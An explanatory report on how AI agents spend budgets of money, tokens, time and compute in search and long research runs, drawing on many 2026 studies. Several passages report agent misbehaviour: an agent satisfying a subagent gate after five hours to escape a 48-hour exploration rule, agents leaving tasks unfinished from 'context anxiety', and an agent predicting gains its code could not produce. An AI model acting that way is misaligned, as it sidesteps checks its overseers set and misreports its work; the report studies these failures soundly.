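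The budget rule accounts for a good part of this. With 10 calls, the repeated runs on GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.8%. A tree search that picked lines at random scored 21.5% because it spread its calls over poor leads. Adding the critic's values raised the score to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%. This is better evidence for using the remaining budget than the tracker experiments, because the last step changed only the rule for picking lines. The gain also doesn't depend on the model understanding a number in its prompt.

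Li and colleagues prove that the search will reach an answer with high probability if the budget is large enough and some line of inquiry keeps making progress. The proof doesn't guarantee that the answer will be correct, and the budget it requires is far larger than any they tested. Suppose there are ten lines of inquiry with values between 0.1 and 1, and a successful line needs seven good steps. Even with the exponent held at 1, a 95% chance of finishing requires about 1,950 steps under the formula, while the experiments allowed at most 20 tool calls.

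The critic also adds cost by reading the history at every step, and the token limit counts only what the model writes, not what it reads. Li and colleagues estimate that this added cost hardly matters because searches make up more than 90% of the total. But they price a search at half a cent, five times the rate in the tracker experiments, where tokens made up most of the bill. Each group charged a single price for all its tool calls. A laboratory agent choosing between a cheap simulation and an expensive measurement would need a rule that also accounts for price, and probably for how much better the measurement is.

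### A placebo for the budget message

The tracker experiments compared a prompt with extra text to one without it, and extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever it is about. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a placebo. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, to repair 136 short Python programs. Each turn, the model wrote a complete program and was then told how many hidden tests it had passed. A hard limit of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts, and the model worked on each program four times under each condition.

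The model repaired the program in 53.5% of runs with no message about the limit, 57.9% with a sentence that stated the budget, and 60.7% with a placebo sentence that said only that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. The success rate with the budget sentence was 2.8 points lower than with the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Under a tighter limit of about one attempt, it was 4.2 points lower.

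Nabi and colleagues also tested a countdown, which is closer to what the Budget Tracker does. The model succeeded in 58.0% of runs when each turn showed how many tokens remained, and in 58.7% when each turn carried a neutral line about a log entry. This comparison used fewer runs, so it could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

The unrelated sentence produced a gain of 7.2 points, more than any of the tracker's gains on web search and about as much as its gain on customer service with 10 calls. Those gains could therefore come partly from the extra text, though nobody knows whether an unrelated sentence would have the same effect on other models and tasks. The tracker's 18.6-point gain on software issues is harder to explain this way.

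The two coding experiments also gave the agent very different amounts of freedom. A model that gets two attempts and must write a whole program each time has almost nothing to allocate, while an agent with 50 commands can decide when to stop reading files and start editing them. Nabi and colleagues add that a model can count its remaining calls exactly but can't reliably estimate its token use, so a display of calls might be more useful. Their result is strong evidence against adding a budget message to short jobs under a token limit, at least with small open models, but much weaker evidence about long jobs with a limit on calls. A useful follow-up would compare the tracker with a neutral block of the same length on SWE-bench Verified.

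### Newer models and training

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the Budget Tracker experiment on a 2026 frontier model, with the budget display as the only difference. Several related experiments on newer models suggest that the display solves only part of the problem.

Lin and colleagues found over-optimistic forecasts in models that could see how much of their budget they had used, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In runs that eventually failed, these models predicted success more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget. In a simulated warehouse, projecting the final cost from average spending so far was often as accurate as the model's own forecast.

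Training might teach a model to make better use of the display. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports on agents that saw their total and remaining budgets during training and earned rewards that depended on the budget. These agents stayed within budget and succeeded within it more often than untrained models and models trained only to finish the task. Some of the improvement carried over to budget sizes they hadn't seen in training. But with limits on API calls, spending still depended much more on how hard the task was than on how many calls the prompt allowed.

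*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a similar approach for a small search model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training, the model needed a budget of three to match the accuracy that the strongest competing method reached with a budget of four. Results from models without such training may therefore understate how much showing the budget can help.

### Agents that hurry and agents that pad

A limit can also make an agent rush. In 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described what it called "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. *Lost in Context* (2026) links such behaviour to poor forecasts of token use. Models that gave up on problems because of context anxiety overestimated the tokens they would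 need by about 24%, while models that attempted the problems without it underestimated by 19%.

Evidence from NVIDIA is mixed on whether an accurate display corrects an agent's false belief about its remaining space. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a live gauge of how full the context window was and a tool for replacing old material with a summary. The prompt advised them to consider summarising only once the window was 85% full, and a warning appeared near the limit. In a test with a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the warning by giving its answer, although it could have summarised and continued. The other three models mostly summarised.

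When Devoto and colleagues removed the advice about 85%, Kimi K3 began summarising when its 128,000-token window was a median of 29% full, instead of about 84%. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from 83% to 40% in a window twice as large. In large windows, both scored about 8 points lower without the advice than when the scaffold managed the window for them. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its timing less, and its accuracy didn't drop in the same way. One sentence of advice made a large difference to how some models responded to the gauge, so there is reason to suspect that the Budget Tracker's spending advice matters as much as its count. The comparison with money is loose, though, because an agent can recover space by summarising but can't recover money it has spent.

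Agents can also spend more than a task needs when their budget is large. *EcoAgent-Bench* gave three models 72 questions that cheap sources could answer, with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units. Average spending rose with each increase for all three models, from 34 to 90 units for GPT-5.4 and from 116 to 248 for Gemini, but their choices about what to buy did not improve. Gemini bought an expensive deep-research service for 1.4% of the questions under the two smaller budgets and for 19.4% under the largest, though no question needed it. On separate questions that did need the service, GPT-5.4 bought it for only 3 of 115, even with twice the required budget.

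The same encouragement to spend can therefore help or do harm, depending on the question. Liu and colleagues tested an explicit version on BrowseComp. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, it was told that it still had budget left and should look further. The agent without the tracker improved for a while and then levelled off, while the agent with it kept improving. BrowseComp questions reward persistence, but on the EcoAgent-Bench questions that need little research, the same message would probably have led to more unnecessary work.

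Agents that can check their budget don't always use it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research runs in which the agents could check their tokens, computing and time at any moment. Both runs finished with more than half of their API money unspent.

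## How do agents spend days of time and thousands of dollars on open-ended research?

Agents given several days and thousands of dollars for open-ended research have tended to run out of one resource while leaving another largely unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, gives the fullest account. In it, the two agents already mentioned left more than half of their model credit unspent, while a third spent all of its credit in just over two days and couldn't use the nearly 100 hours that remained. In a separate project, an agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks, mostly on large experiments that added little to its early gains. There have been too few runs to show how common either pattern is.

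### Two unpublished papers as the test

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a strong research paper that isn't public yet, then ask the people who wrote it to grade the agent's work. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Benchmarks such as ResearchGym score agents with code-based tests instead, which requires someone to define success in advance.

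The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The one called Personas examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other, called TabPFN, concerns an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. The alarm should sound when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse, and stay silent when the difference is harmless.

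Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. It had 120 hours, $3,000 of Claude credit, separate credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs), a virtual machine and open access to the web. The papers' authors helped set these amounts to cover one question from each paper, although the original projects took much longer and used far more GPU-hours. In the logs, the agents often checked their balances, but they had to ask for them, whereas an agent with the Budget Tracker does not.

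Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times. They patched a bug in the scaffold and asked for more readable versions of both papers. They also extended the deadline by 24 hours because both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewers still rated below acceptance.

The original authors rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1. Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had his own answer to the question, so they may have marked the agents down for taking a different route. That probably didn't decide the outcome, because both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The spending figures come from logs, so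 the graders' opinions don't affect them.

### Where the money went

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports what each Opus agent spent in total. The table also includes a later run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the TabPFN question. The last two columns are calculated using 144 hours for the Opus runs and about 50 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Run | Model credit spent | GPU credit spent | Model spending per hour | How long $3,000 lasts at that rate |
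|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, Opus 4.8 | $1,130 of $3,000 (38%) | $392 of $500 (78%) | $8 | 16 days |
| TabPFN, Opus 4.8 | $1,235 of $3,000 (41%) | $69 of $100 (69%) | $9 | 15 days |
| TabPFN, GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,000 of $3,000 (100%) | not reported | about $60 | 2 days |

An agent that spread its $3,000 evenly over six days would spend about $21 an hour. The Opus agents spent less than half of that, and GPT-5.6 Sol spent nearly three times as much.

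The Opus agents used most of their GPU credit, so they could have run fewer further experiments than their unspent model credit suggests. The Personas agent finished with $1,870 of Claude credit but only $108 of GPU credit. Its last experiment ran on three A100 GPUs for nine hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $54, so the agent could have afforded two more like it.

The model credit still had good uses. Africa criticised the Personas agent for measuring traits mainly by counting words from a list. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then looked for vocabulary typical of that trait, which could make its control over the model look better than it was. It used language models as judges only to confirm some of the runs. More judging would probably have drawn on the model credit and needed little GPU time. The agent could also have read more, since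 its paper cited 16 works and the original authors' paper cited 52. The TabPFN agent was told to use a prepaid $60 credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available to it, but never did.

Technical trouble doesn't explain the spending. Nine of the coauthors surveyed before the runs expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, which is a common way for software agents to waste money, but none did. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the problem. Both graders were impressed that the agents ran real experiments using hundreds of GPU-hours without difficulty.

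### Forty-two hours planned, five hours used

In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues barred them from writing their papers during the first 48 hours. An agent could start earlier only if a subagent, a separate instance of the model with its own task, judged that the agent had explored enough.

The exception made the rule easy to get around. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it tested one, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two. The subagent approved its exploration at the first request, and the agent moved on after five hours. The TabPFN agent's subagent refused twice, so exploration continued into the second day, but the agent still committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

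Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and dropped it after a small test. The Personas agent hoped to show that training a trait into a model also changes behaviour that the training didn't cover, but an early test found no such effect. The agent then spent much more computing repeating this negative result on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at about seven GPU-hours per repetition, and on Llama 3. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internals would be better than methods that ignore them.

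Small tests often miss real effects. The probability that a test detects a real effect is called its power. Suppose an agent has three ideas that would all work, and tests them from most to least ambitious with a power of 30%. It keeps the first idea that passes and never returns to one that failed. It will keep the most ambitious idea 30% of the time, the next one 21% of the time and the least ambitious 15% of the time. In the remaining 34% of cases, it will conclude that nothing works. With a power of 80%, it would keep the most ambitious idea 80% of the time and reject all three less than 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how much an agent spends on testing an idea before abandoning it. Starting with the most ambitious idea is sensible if the agent tests it properly or is willing to come back to it.

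The graders' reviews suggest that the early test misled only the Personas agent. Africa thought the agent's small, hand-made datasets were largely responsible for its failure to produce the wider changes in behaviour, which are hard to produce anyway. Repeating the experiment on larger models wouldn't fix a problem with the data. Nguyen wrote that in his own experience the signals the TabPFN agent had tried don't work, so that agent was probably right to drop them. Its mistake was to conclude from a few failures that no such signal could work, and then not to look for another in the 100 hours it had left.

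### Was it sensible to stop?

After settling on a direction, both agents alternated between follow-up experiments and revisions. The TabPFN agent put its paper through ten rounds of AI review, and the paper scored 4 out of 10 every time. The Personas agent's score rose from 3 to 4 and stayed there, while the number of weaknesses listed by the reviewer rose from 10 to 20. Many of these were weaknesses that Africa and Nguyen later found most serious, but the reviews mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they did this honestly as far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell from the logs. When a fair comparison with a rival method overturned the Personas paper's main claim, the agent accepted the result.

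The TabPFN agent declared itself finished 3.5 hours before the original deadline. Kirgis and colleagues treat the unspent money and hours as a failure, because they had encouraged the agents to use their budgets and the papers fell short of the agents' own standard. One could also argue that the agents were right to stop if another $1,000 would only have produced more caveats.

The extra 24 hours give this argument some support. The Personas agent used them for the nine-hour experiment on three A100s, which tested a new method and failed decisively. The TabPFN agent got another weak reject. Kirgis and colleagues believe more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults, because the graders objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number.

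But this only shows that the agents had little left to gain from the approaches they were already pursuing. The Personas agent never seriously tested two other methods in its original plan. Either agent could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts and asked it for a new approach, but although both routinely used subagents for other jobs, they rarely used them to start again. So the agents probably left money unspent because they had no new idea to spend it on, and telling them to spend more wouldn't have fixed that. The task may have made things worse by requiring a paper. An agent allowed to report that its approaches had failed and return the remaining money might have been more useful than one that had to present the failure as a discovery.

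Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour. Models learn from text written by people, and a person can't read and revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but an agent can. PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models within a time limit, offers some support. According to a note on its leaderboard, the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by telling an agent how many revisions it could complete in the time remaining.

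### The run that spent everything in two days

To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the papers' poor quality, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent had the same $3,000 budget and six-day limit, and it spent all the money in just over two days.

It spent most of that time moving between hypotheses. By the time it started a larger test of one candidate, it had spent most of its credit. The few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of drafts, and the paper it submitted had badly formatted figures and no appendices. It improved on the Opus run in one way, by finding and using a dataset in which the data had changed naturally, while the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on changes it made artificially.

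Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, described this run as failing "the same test in reverse". A simple formula shows why that is a fair description. If an agent has an amount *B*ᵢ of each resource it needs and uses it at an average rate *r*ᵢ, the work can continue for

> *T* = minᵢ (*B*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

An agent's work ends when it runs out of either time or money. The Opus agents ran out of time, since they had six days and their money would have lasted about two weeks at the rate they were spending it. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money after about 50 of its 144 hours. Each agent spent money at a rate that didn't suit the time it had. GPT-5.6 Sol's unused hours mattered because its paper was unfinished and it couldn't do anything more without paying for tokens.

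An agent in that position could run fewer subagents at once. It could also start long training jobs earlier and wait for them, because waiting uses time and GPU credit but almost no tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol instead used up its tokens on quick hypotheses before the slower experiments began.

The scaffold also influenced the result, because it didn't let the agent finish early with money and time to spare, as the Opus agents had. A program around Codex checked whether the agent had used up any of its budgets. If it hadn't, the program had another instance of GPT-5.6 Sol review the draft and then sent the agent back to work. The agent also ran in a mode called "ultra", which coordinates several agents and may have raised the hourly cost. The model, the mode or the restarting program could explain the difference in spending, and a single run isn't enough to separate their effects.

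This limits what the GPT-5.6 Sol run can confirm. The run strengthens the case that OpenClaw wasn't the only cause of the weak papers, since a different model in a different scaffold also ran tests that were too small and produced nothing new. But it doesn't confirm that agents leave their budgets unspent. The evidence for that comes from the two main Opus runs, with some support from two pilot runs without extended reasoning, in which the agents submitted their papers within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues base their conclusions on these five runs, which cover two research questions.

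OpenClaw may still have contributed to the poor budgeting. A bug forced the scaffold to restart the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time, which could make it harder to keep to a schedule. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts, though a comparison of two runs is weak evidence. A reader commenting on the team's essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argued that budgeting time and deciding when to move on look like properties of the whole system, including the scaffold. After the pilots, the team had asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold. The model made broad changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

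The team plans to repeat the exercise on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Using Fable 5 may be difficult because Anthropic has deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and the team was still seeking access in August. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the project aims to release a new evaluation every month or two. Results from the follow-up runs could change the conclusions considerably, but they don't seem to be public yet, although a short search could miss them. Arvind Narayanan, one of the project's leaders, doubts that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, but MINT Research quotes him as "very open" to the possibility that agents' judgement and creativity will improve quickly.

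### Ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours

A much longer project led to a different kind of waste. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent the job of designing an image-recognition model that could compare only channels, the separate features it extracts from the whole image, whereas most vision transformers compare different positions in the image. The agent proposed a change, wrote the code, trained the model and kept the change only if accuracy improved. It tested about 100 hypotheses this way on three sets of images, starting with the small CIFAR-10 and finishing with the much larger ImageNet-1K.

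The agent received detailed information about the size of each experiment. Its instructions limited the number of parameters in the model and the amount of computation it could require, and before every submission a program recalculated both figures and estimated the running time. The agent could run only one experiment at a time on a shared cluster. But Safdar and Saadeldin describe no running balance of GPU-hours, so the agent apparently had an estimate of what the next job would use but no total for what the project had used or had left. They also didn't log tokens systematically and only estimated afterwards that the agent had used tens of millions, so its token use was unmetered.

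They did save tokens effectively by making the agent end its turn as soon as it submitted a job and having a small program wake it when the job finished. Queues and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks, and the agent used no tokens while it waited. Staying active during such waits may be expensive. MINT Research reports that an agent in an earlier experiment by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues built an iPhone app for $25 in 45 minutes, but that getting it into the App Store brought the total to about $1,000. Some of the extra cost may have come from the agent staying active during Apple's ten-day review.

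About 130 of the roughly 150 jobs ran for at least five minutes. Their median length was 2.5 hours, and the longest took about six days. If the longest job ran on two GPUs, as jobs in the final phase did, it used about 288 GPU-hours, or 12% of the project's total. The shorter half of these 130 jobs together used at most about 14%, even if they all ran on two GPUs.

Most of the improvement came from the cheap end of this range. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 27 percentage points over the project's first two stages, and 21 of those points came from the first change. The table shows how quickly returns fell in the first stage.

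| Hypotheses | Changes kept | Average gain per change kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

The large ImageNet runs used most of the project's computing. In those runs, the agent kept two of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a point is harder to gain on ImageNet, and somebody has to test a design at full size before claiming it works. Still, after the agent found its best ImageNet design, its next five hypotheses were narrow variations on it, and all failed. The agent wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the next turn.

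Some of the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Four of the changes that the agent kept in the first stage improved accuracy by 0.04 points or less, which is at most four more of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images classified correctly. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't repeat every successful run with a different random starting point. The rule for accepting changes let the agent keep ideas on evidence as weak as the test that led the Personas agent to abandon one.

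Cheap experiments could also produce results that didn't hold at a larger scale. On CIFAR-10, the agent gained 0.68 points of accuracy by turning off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, it gained 0.77 points by turning a mild version back on. The agent had carried over its CIFAR-10 settings and rechecked them only after a human told it to. Some training details also changed between the datasets, so scale may not fully explain the difference.

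The long unproductive stretch in the first stage ended after the humans gave the agent access to research papers and permission to change the code. More computing had not ended it. The share of hypotheses that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. Safdar and Saadeldin made several changes at once, including new instructions that encouraged original mechanisms, so they can't say which one helped.

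They argue that the workflow caused most of the agent's caution, because an agent that must keep or discard changes one at a time can't develop two designs in parallel or combine two ideas that each fail alone. But the agent was also sometimes more cautious than the rules required. After a bold idea failed, it made several safe proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. How much of the caution came from the workflow and how much from the agent is an informed guess, since the study had only one agent, one problem and no human researcher working under the same conditions.

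The workflow also had no stopping step. Its last instruction sent the agent back to the beginning, so the humans had to decide when further experiments were no longer worth running. They ended the project after the eighteenth ImageNet hypothesis rather than spend another week of processor time confirming a gain of 0.26 points.

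## How does a limit on time or computation change the research an agent does?

A short limit on time or computation steers an agent towards ideas that show a benefit quickly. A longer limit lets the agent attempt harder work, but it often wastes the extra time unless it can tell whether its results are improving. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning and mathematics, where researchers have set limits from five minutes for one experiment to three days for a whole attempt.

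### A model has no clock

A language model produces tokens one after another without recording how much time has passed. The same answer might take two seconds on one server and ten on a busier one. Tool calls make elapsed time even harder to estimate, because a command that trains a network for nine hours may add no more text to the model's input than one that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold therefore has to include the time in the agent's input, or the agent has to look it up with a tool call.

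*Interoception*, a 2026 course report by Singh, a Stanford student, tested whether training could teach a small model to pace itself. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers, with a deadline between 1 and 40 seconds. It worked in chunks of up to 128 tokens, and each chunk took about 4.5 seconds on a simulated clock. After every chunk, a message gave the elapsed and remaining time.

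Singh measured pacing by the correlation between the deadline and when the model answered. A value near 1 means the model took longer when it had more time, and a value near 0 means the deadline made no difference. Before any training, the correlation was 0.79 and the model solved 15% of the puzzles. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the model solved 55%, but the correlation fell to about zero. It gave no answer to 42% of the puzzles, and when it did answer, it took on average more than four times as long as allowed.

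Singh then tried rewarding both accuracy and timing. With a small bonus for timing, the model still ignored the deadline. With a larger one, it paced itself very well (0.90) but solved only 17% of the puzzles. No version that kept to the deadline solved more than 21%. This may be partly because Singh had switched off the cut-off, so a late answer could still earn the full reward for correctness, and more time can only help on a puzzle like this.

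This is one student project with one small model and mostly one run per setting, so it is weak evidence about how frontier models treat deadlines. But it does suggest that an agent might ignore a clock it can see because its training rewarded it for doing so.

Agents can also notice the time and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an agent in Claude Code whose training log stopped updating at 12:57 pm. Over about the next eight hours, the agent checked the log at least six times and noted that the timestamp was stuck. It decided that the computer was probably holding back the output and kept waiting for a job that had crashed.

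### Five minutes per experiment

One solution is to take timekeeping away from the agent. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent tries to improve the training of a language model. His announcement, reposted by Garry's List in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, describes each experiment as a complete training run that lasts exactly five minutes.

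The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) describes how the repository worked in late March. A human writes the instructions in one file, and the agent may edit only the training script. A third file, which prepares the data, stays fixed. The agent proposes a change, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

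The time limit makes very different changes comparable, because every version gets the same five minutes on the same processor, whether the agent doubles the size of the network or replaces the rule that adjusts its weights. A limit on the number of training steps would favour large networks, which do more computation in each step. Under Karpathy's time limit, a slower network has to learn enough from each step to make up for taking fewer of them.

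The rule also favours changes that pay off early. Suppose that two designs reach these scores after *t* minutes of training (the numbers are invented):

> small network: 0.95 + 0.25/√*t*
>
> large network: 0.85 + 0.50/√*t*

After five minutes, the small network scores 1.06 and the large one 1.07 (lower is better), so the agent rejects the large network. The large network overtakes the small one after six and a quarter minutes, and after an hour it scores 0.91 to the small network's 0.98. A processor twice as fast would also change the decision, because it would fit ten minutes of the original training into five, and the large network would win with 1.01 to the small one's 1.03. Verdent's *What Is AutoResearch?*, a software vendor's guide, warns that the best settings on a data-centre processor will differ from those on a consumer graphics card, and that scores from the two machines aren't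 comparable.

Reversals like this occur in real training. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) reports one in looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. With a short training budget, the selection procedure chose shallower backpropagation (the calculation of how to correct the network's weights) and a learning rate of 0.016. With a long budget, it chose deeper backpropagation and half that learning rate.

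An agent that can choose how long to train can sometimes succeed with an idea that does poorly at first. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, give an example from a competition to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. Their agent added a second prediction task to its model, and the score got worse. According to the logs, training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and the error was still falling. The agent then trained a larger model for longer and scored well enough for a bronze medal, and later refinements raised the score to gold. Under a five-minute rule, the agent couldn't have extended the training.

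An autoresearch gain may not last when training runs longer, so somebody has to run the original and improved scripts for much longer and compare the results. This matters especially when the gain comes from tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The looped models show that the best learning rate can depend on how long training lasts. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports that its specially trained agents improved the autoresearch score by 5% by choosing better hyperparameters.

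The five-minute rule limits the length of each experiment but not of the whole project. The loop runs until somebody stops it, so an agent left alone for a week could start about 2,000 training runs, each within the limit.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A fixed amount of computation can pay for one long attempt at a task or several short ones. If a short attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

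> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five attempts give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. But if the task takes more work than fits into a short attempt, each attempt has no chance of success, and repeating it doesn't help. Somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a program with tests and much harder for a research paper.

*More compute, more capability* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many tasks require a minimum number of tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need. An agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In a simulated network attack that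 would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. Sixty separate attempts of one million tokens each would probably all fail, even though they would use twice that amount in total.

The limit affects how capable an agent appears to be. AISI estimated that, with up to 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models can complete 80% of cybersecurity tasks that would take a person about two hours. With up to 50 million tokens, they can do the same for tasks that would take a person 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger limit, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster with it. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

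Some current agents can make good use of long budgets, since AISI's curves keep rising at large limits and the AIRA2 agent went on improving for 72 hours. Agents in 2024 seemed unable to do this. In RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better with longer budgets. Neither the AISI study nor the AIRA2 study compares agents with people working to the same deadline, so people may still gain more from each extra hour.

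Some agents don't use all the time they have. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test of how well agents improve AI systems, the agents with the two highest scores spent between 24 and 37 hours over five runs. Agents running on GPT models spent 9 to 12 hours, and typically began training after 11 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for the others. The longer searches may have produced the better scores, or better agents may find more things worth trying.

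Several short attempts are more useful if the agent can carry over what it has learned. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a series of related tasks of 15, 30 or 60 minutes each, either keeping its memory between tasks or starting fresh each time. With more time per task, memory gave the agent a better first solution but a smaller advantage at the end, probably because the agent without memory had time to catch up. There were only three repetitions at each length, so the pattern may not hold.

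### Another twelve hours in ResearchGym

Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym from five papers that had received distinctions at leading conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. The main agent ran on GPT-5 and had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model credit. It tried each task three times and beat the strongest older method in one of the 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the paper's own method, which suggests that the agent could do good research despite its low success rate.

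The agent made most of its progress early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours. To see whether it had just run out of time, Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The agent spent much of the extra time and money on retries, and its results didn't improve. A resumed run also starts with a long, cluttered history, which seems to have made the agent worse at keeping track of its work. A fresh agent told at the start that it had 24 hours might have done better.

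In the logs, the agent tended to settle on the first approach that ran and then keep patching it. On one task, more than 20 runs produced methods with different names that all followed the same recipe. The agent also started compute-intensive training before checking that its code worked, and it did not leave enough time at the end for grading and fair comparisons.

Better ideas alone wouldn't have fixed this. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the paper's winning method, it still couldn't beat the older methods. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan followed the description faithfully, but its program never generated any of the artificial data that the method depends on. Even so, the agent predicted that "returns should improve substantially".

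Claude Code on Opus 4.5 and Codex on GPT-5.2 had 24 hours and $20, and ran into similar problems. All of these models are at least several generations old, so the success rate is an outdated measure of what agents can do. The failures are more likely to still apply, because agents using newer models also gave up on ideas too early in the six-day runs.

### Searching while experiments run

Hambardzumyan and colleagues identify a different cause of slow progress. An agent that runs one experiment at a time has to wait for each result, and on tasks that need heavy computation, it may test only one to 20 candidate solutions a day. That is too few for many search methods, which rely on comparing large numbers of candidates.

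AIRA2 keeps the search going by using eight agents, each with its own GPU. A central program stores every solution and its score. When an agent finishes, the program immediately gives it an earlier solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine, without waiting for the other seven. With *N* solutions, ranked from 1 for the best, the probability that the program picks the solution with rank *r* is

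> *P*(*r*) = (*N* − *r* + 1)^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ (*N* − *j* + 1)^(1/*T*)

where *j* runs over all the ranks. The number *T* controls how strongly the program prefers the best solutions, and in the experiments it was 0.2. With ten solutions, the program would pick the best 45% of the time and the fifth-best about 4% of the time. A weak solution therefore still has some chance of leading to something better.

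Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 past machine-learning competitions. The table shows its average percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entries it beat. All four versions ran on Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, agents build on shared solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, agents always start from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
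| Eight GPUs, agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Eight GPUs running for three hours scored slightly higher than one GPU running for a day, at 59.9 compared with 56.8, using the same 24 GPU-hours. The larger benefit is that the result arrived 21 hours sooner. When the eight agents always started from scratch, they gained almost nothing after the first day and finished with a score close to the single GPU's.

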